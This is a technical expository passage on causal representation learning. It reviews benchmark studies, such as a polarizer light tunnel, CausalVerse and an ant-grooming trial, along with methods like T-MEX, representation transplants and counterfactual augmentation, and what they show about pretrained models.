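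Researchers would have trouble finding a speed that is missing from the training data of a generator trained on web video. They could avoid this problem by simulating a world with an unfamiliar physical law. For example, they could show the model several objects falling sideways, then have it continue a clip of a new object moving at a new speed.

A model could answer correctly using a rule that works only slightly beyond the familiar cases. Researchers could also set the activations that represent speed to values outside the training range and check whether the generated ball follows the path the equations predict. If the same edit worked for balls and squares of every colour, it would be good evidence that the model has one variable for speed and applies one law to it.

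## What explicit causal methods deliver alone and on top of pretrained models

Researchers rarely know the true variables behind real data, so they can't easily use it to test whether CRL methods find the separate variables that pretrained video models seem to lack. Developers have therefore mostly tested CRL methods on synthetic data built to satisfy the methods' own assumptions.

### A light tunnel with known controls

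Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, used an optical experiment as a test. A lamp with red, green and blue LEDs shines through two rotating polarizers into a camera. The five controls are the three brightness levels and the polarizers' angles, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. The light that reaches the camera is roughly proportional to

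$$\cos^2(\theta_1-\theta_2) + \text{a small constant},$$

so the image is darkest when the polarizers are at right angles. Reflections from the frames also reveal each polarizer's own position. An ordinary network trained with the controls as labels could reliably work out all five from new images, so the images contain the necessary information.

Gamella and colleagues then tried three CRL methods, each from a different family. They also ran each method on a simulator that produces similar images and sensor readings without noise.

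The contrastive method received 10,000 images from normal operation and 10,000 from each of five interventions, one per control. Its features had an average correlation with the true controls of 0.89 on simulated images but only 0.29 on real images, where it also returned very different causal graphs each time it ran. Since the main difference between the two datasets is noise, Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is highly sensitive to it.

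The multiview method looks for what two kinds of measurement have in common. It recovered the lamp's colours from the camera images and the light sensors. It failed to recover a polarizer's angle from the images and an angle sensor, although that sensor reads the angle almost perfectly. The third method, CITRIS, learns from sequences labelled with which control changed at each step. Its features explained on average only 9% of the variation in their matching controls on real data and 12% on simulated data. Noise can't be the main cause of these two failures, because both methods did about as badly without it.

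Gamella and colleagues could not rule out that a different network or more data would have helped the multiview method and CITRIS. They chose the causal relations among the controls, so the experiment tests only whether the methods can recover causes from images. It does not show that pretraining does better, because they did not test a large pretrained model.

### Blocks of variables in simulated scenes

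Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *CausalVerse*, tested CRL on detailed computer-generated scenes, including a ball on a slope, a cylinder pressing on a spring and light bending through a material. They measured how well each feature matched a single variable, and how much of the variation in a whole block of variables the features explained together:

| Method | Correlation with single variables | Variation explained in the block |
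|---|---|---|
| Supervised, with true variables as labels | 0.99 | 99% |
| Sufficient Change | 0.58 | 91% |
| Contrastive | 0.43 | 97% |
| Multiview | 0.40 | 84% |
| Mechanism Sparsity | 0.26 | 32% |

Three of the four CRL methods kept most of the information but mixed the variables together. Zimmermann and colleagues' contrastive training gave a similar result when they placed no limits on the features. On videos, no method's correlation with single variables exceeded about 0.25.

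### Young methods and mismatched assumptions

Defenders can reply that these are research prototypes. Gamella and colleagues had trouble finding public, tested code and found that small implementation choices changed the results drastically. They argue that the theory is already quite advanced and the field now needs more engineering.

Some of the tests also violated the methods' assumptions. Sufficient Change needs at least $2n+1$ domains to separate $n$ changing variables, so five variables need 11 domains, but the main *CausalVerse* test had four. When Chen and colleagues generated a scene with enough domains, the correlation with single variables clearly improved. The multiview and contrastive methods were designed to recover blocks of variables, so their low scores on single variables are expected.

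This reply explains the failures but doesn't help a user much, because every real camera is noisy and someone who doesn't know the hidden variables can't tell how many domains they need.

Defenders also object that correlations between the true variables can inflate the scores (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*). This is a good reason to distrust high scores, but it can't explain the low ones in the light tunnel. Gamella and colleagues also scored CITRIS on independently chosen controls, which removes the problem.

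Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024) show in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* that 30 existing identifiability results rely on the same idea, that some of the hidden variables, or their distribution, stay the same across known parts of the data. For example, two photographs of one object share its shape. This invariance need not come from a causal intervention, though finding the arrows between variables often requires causal assumptions. The result makes CRL methods easier to adapt, but it narrows the difference between CRL and pretraining, which already uses related data such as neighbouring video frames.

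### What accuracy misses in an ant trial

Explicit causal reasoning is already useful for deciding what a pretrained model has to get right. *Smoke and Mirrors in Causal Downstream Tasks* (Cadei, Lindorfer and colleagues, 2024) examines whether two kinds of microparticle lead ants to groom each other by different amounts. The researchers applied one kind of particle, chosen at random, to one ant in each group of three, then filmed the group. Because the particles were assigned at random, the difference in average grooming is the causal effect. The remaining problem is recognising grooming in the video, which looks like an ordinary classification task.

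Cadei and colleagues trained 6,480 classifiers based on pretrained image models, including CLIP and DINOv2. Classification accuracy was not a reliable guide to how well a model estimated the effect. The reason is that the effect depends on whether the errors cancel between the two groups:

$$\text{bias} = (\hat p_A - p_A) - (\hat p_B - p_B).$$

Here $p_A$ is the true share of frames with grooming under particle A, $\hat p_A$ is the model's estimate of it, and $p_B$ and $\hat p_B$ are the corresponding shares for particle B. Suppose each particle has 1,000 frames, with grooming in 300 for A and 200 for B. The true effect is then 10 percentage points.

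| Accuracy | Errors | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 25 missed and 25 false alarms for each particle | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| 95% | 100 missed, all for A | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
| 95% | 100 false alarms, all for A | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| 90% | 50 missed and 50 false alarms for each particle | 30% | 20% | 10 points |

Choosing the model by accuracy could therefore lead us to pick the second model, which finds no effect, over the last, which gives the right answer. Cadei and colleagues prove that the bias can be as large as the error rate divided by the smaller group's share of the data. With 5% errors, the bias can reach 10 points if the groups are equal, and 25 points if only a fifth of the frames are for particle A.

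Biologists often label one experiment at a time, so the labelled frames may come from unrepresentative conditions. A classifier trained on them may then make systematic errors under other conditions. Choosing the frames to label at random avoids this. A pretrained encoder can also keep irrelevant information about the experimental conditions, which the classifier may use as a shortcut.

Even rounding the model's output can bias the result. Suppose grooming occurs only in unclear frames, and the model correctly gives each of them a 40% chance of showing it. Particle A has 500 such frames out of 1,000, and particle B has 250 out of 1,000. Averaging the probabilities gives the correct rates, 20% and 10%. If the software first rounds each probability to yes or no, both rates become zero and the estimated effect disappears.

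Existing CRL methods did not fit this trial. Interventional methods would need somebody to control the grooming, which is practically impossible and would make detecting it from video unnecessary. Multiview methods would need pairs of frames known to show the same or different behaviour, which again requires information about the behaviour in advance. The ant trial therefore supports using causal reasoning to design and evaluate a model, but not replacing the pretrained encoder with a CRL method. Yao, Rancati and colleagues later reported that a method based on their invariance principle gave better effect estimates on the same data.

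### Treating a representation as a measurement

Yao, Huang and colleagues treat a learned feature as an instrument's reading. A good thermometer responds to temperature, and once the temperature is known, its reading should contain no further information about altitude. Likewise, the classifier's output in the ant trial should depend on grooming, but not on the particle once the grooming is known.

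Their score, T-MEX, uses a statistical test to check whether each true variable is still related to each feature when the other true variables are held fixed. The score is the number of results that differ from the intended pattern, so zero is best. The second model in the ant example would fail because it misses a third of the grooming frames for particle A and none for particle B.

In a simulation, Yao, Huang and colleagues used a learned feature to adjust for a hidden common cause. When they mixed two other variables into the feature, it still explained 94% of the variation in the common cause, but its T-MEX score rose from an average of 0.12 to 2, and the estimated effect became much more biased.

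They also applied T-MEX to 2,400 models for the ant trial and compared those with at least 80% accuracy. Models with a score of zero had significantly less biased effect estimates than models with a score of one. The zero-score models were also more accurate on average, so T-MEX may partly be picking out better classifiers. T-MEX can work with a somewhat unrepresentative set of labelled frames, whereas measuring the bias directly needs a set that closely matches the whole trial.

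A model with a perfect T-MEX score can still estimate an effect incorrectly. Suppose a model misses 20% of grooming frames and raises a false alarm in 5% of the others, whichever particle the ants received. Its estimates are 27.5% for A and 20% for B, so the estimated effect is 7.5 points instead of 10. The paper allows for this by requiring a direct measurement when the hidden variable is the treatment or the outcome. When the hidden variable is a common cause, any one-to-one transformation of it is enough, given a suitable method of adjustment.

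### Causal constraints on learned features

Other researchers add causal assumptions to a model's features instead of only checking its output. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim use the fact that a prediction can combine a guess about a hidden cause with a rule for what follows from it. In the shorts and ice cream example, the 77% figure combines an 80% chance of sun with buying rates of 90% in sun and 25% without it. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim assume the buying rates are the same everywhere, while the chance of sun varies by place.

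The records fix only the total. A 50% chance of sun with buying rates of 94% and 60% also gives 77%. If the chance of sun in a new town is 20%, the first version predicts that 38% of people in shorts will buy ice cream, and the second predicts 67%. The records therefore can't settle the answer for the new town, but they do limit the possibilities. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim's method looks for a classifier that does as well as possible in the worst of these cases:

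1. Train a network and its final classifier in the ordinary way, then freeze the network.
2. Search for a change to the features that alters the guess about the hidden cause but leaves the rule intact, fits the training data and makes the classifier's loss as large as possible.
3. Add the imagined domain that results to a list, and retrain the final classifier to reduce its worst loss on that list.
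4. Repeat until the worst loss stops changing.

The change in step 2 is called a representation transplant. For a list of features $h$, moving from domain $s$ to domain $s'$ gives

$$h' = h + L\,(A_s - A_{s'})^\top h.$$

Applying the matrix $A_s$ to the features in domain $s$ gives the hidden cause. The matrix $L$ puts a new value into the features, along directions that don't affect the rule's output. Applying $A_{s'}$ to the new features then gives the same hidden cause as applying $A_s$ to the old ones.

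Jalaldoust and Bareinboim tested the method on the coloured digits and two collections of pictures in different styles. They chose the settings without using test data:

| Test | ERM | IRM | CORAL | Transplants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, colour reversed | 10.0% | 10.2% | 9.9% | 76.0% |
| PACS (photos, art, cartoons, sketches) | 85.5% | 83.5% | 86.2% | 84.6% |
| OfficeHome (65 kinds of object in four styles) | 66.5% | 64.3% | 68.7% | 69.3% |

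The result on the digits is impressive, since a rule based on shape can reach only about 75% and invariant risk minimization (IRM) had needed test data for tuning. But that network was small and had no large-scale pretraining. On the two picture tests, which used a network pretrained on ImageNet, the method scored 0.9 points below ordinary training on one and 2.8 points above it on the other. The gain is uncertain because the ERM, IRM and CORAL scores come from the earlier DomainBed study, while the new network's pretraining included AugMix, a robustness technique that may account for some of the difference.

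The method also assumes that the transplanted features match ones that occur in the new domain, which nobody can check in advance. It suits the coloured digits because only the colour cue changes. In sketches, the style may also change how the picture relates to its label, which would break the assumption of a fixed rule.

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim also tested how much this structure reduces accuracy on features from RoBERTa, a pretrained language model. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 answer moral questions under 27 profiles of values, then predicted the answers with the profile hidden. Splitting the prediction into a guess about the profile and a fixed rule lowered accuracy by between 0 and about 5 points, compared with predicting the answer directly. They built the data to meet their assumptions, so the result shows only that the method can work with pretrained features.

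### Separating concepts with a few interventions

Pretraining may leave the right variables mixed together, but a few interventions could then separate them. Lee and colleagues give a method for doing this when the observations are a linear function of the hidden variables. In their model, an intervention holds a set of variables fixed, so the observations stop varying in the directions corresponding to those variables.

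In the earlier example, a different six of the 13 interventions hold each variable fixed, so seven leave altitude free. Every other variable is held fixed in at least one of those seven, so altitude's direction is the only one in which the observations vary in all seven. The researcher doesn't need to know in advance which variables each intervention affects, because they can work it out from the overlaps between the directions. Most earlier theorems assumed unlimited data, but Lee and colleagues also prove limits on the error with a finite number of samples.

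This suggests that pretraining could turn pixels into features that depend linearly on the true variables, as Reizinger and colleagues' theorem allows under its assumptions, and a handful of interventions could then separate the variables and find the direction of the causal links between them. In some biology experiments, researchers can already change several genes at once, which is the kind of intervention this approach needs. However, the approach's mathematical model omits measurement noise, which seems to be why the contrastive method failed in the light tunnel. Features from a large model would probably also be only approximately linear in the variables.

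Recovering only a few chosen concepts from filtered datasets, as Rajendran and colleagues do, needs even less but doesn't reveal the arrows between them.

### Causal assumptions in data and later training

Developers can also use causal knowledge without building a causal graph into the model. Binkyte and colleagues call a method explicit if it derives its training constraints from a graph, and implicit if it encourages causal behaviour through varied data, training objectives or sparsity. They describe how developers can include causal assumptions at each stage of a foundation model's development.

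Before or during pretraining, developers can add counterfactual examples, such as copies of a text with "he" changed to "she". This weakens the link between gender and the rest of the text. In later training, they can specify how the model's output should respond to such a change, for example by requiring a recommendation letter to be equally strong for a man and a woman with the same record. After training, auditors can edit the model's activations to check whether gender still affects the letter.

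These methods don't need a complete graph, but someone must decide which changes should matter. Binkyte and colleagues' hospital simulation shows why this can be difficult. Age affects a patient's chance of readmission partly through laboratory results, which are a legitimate reason for a different prediction. Age is also related to insurance type, which the researchers treat as an unfair reason. Penalizing every effect of age suppressed both and substantially lowered accuracy. The explicit method used the graph to remove insurance and the direct effect of age while keeping the laboratory results. More patient records would not settle which of these effects is fair, because that is a moral judgement.

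Explicit graphs become hard to write and enforce as the number of variables grows. Binkyte and colleagues therefore expect foundation models to rely mostly on implicit methods, with explicit constraints on particular behaviours. Explicit methods can fail if a wrong graph removes a useful cause, and implicit methods can fail if all the sources in a varied dataset share the same hidden bias.
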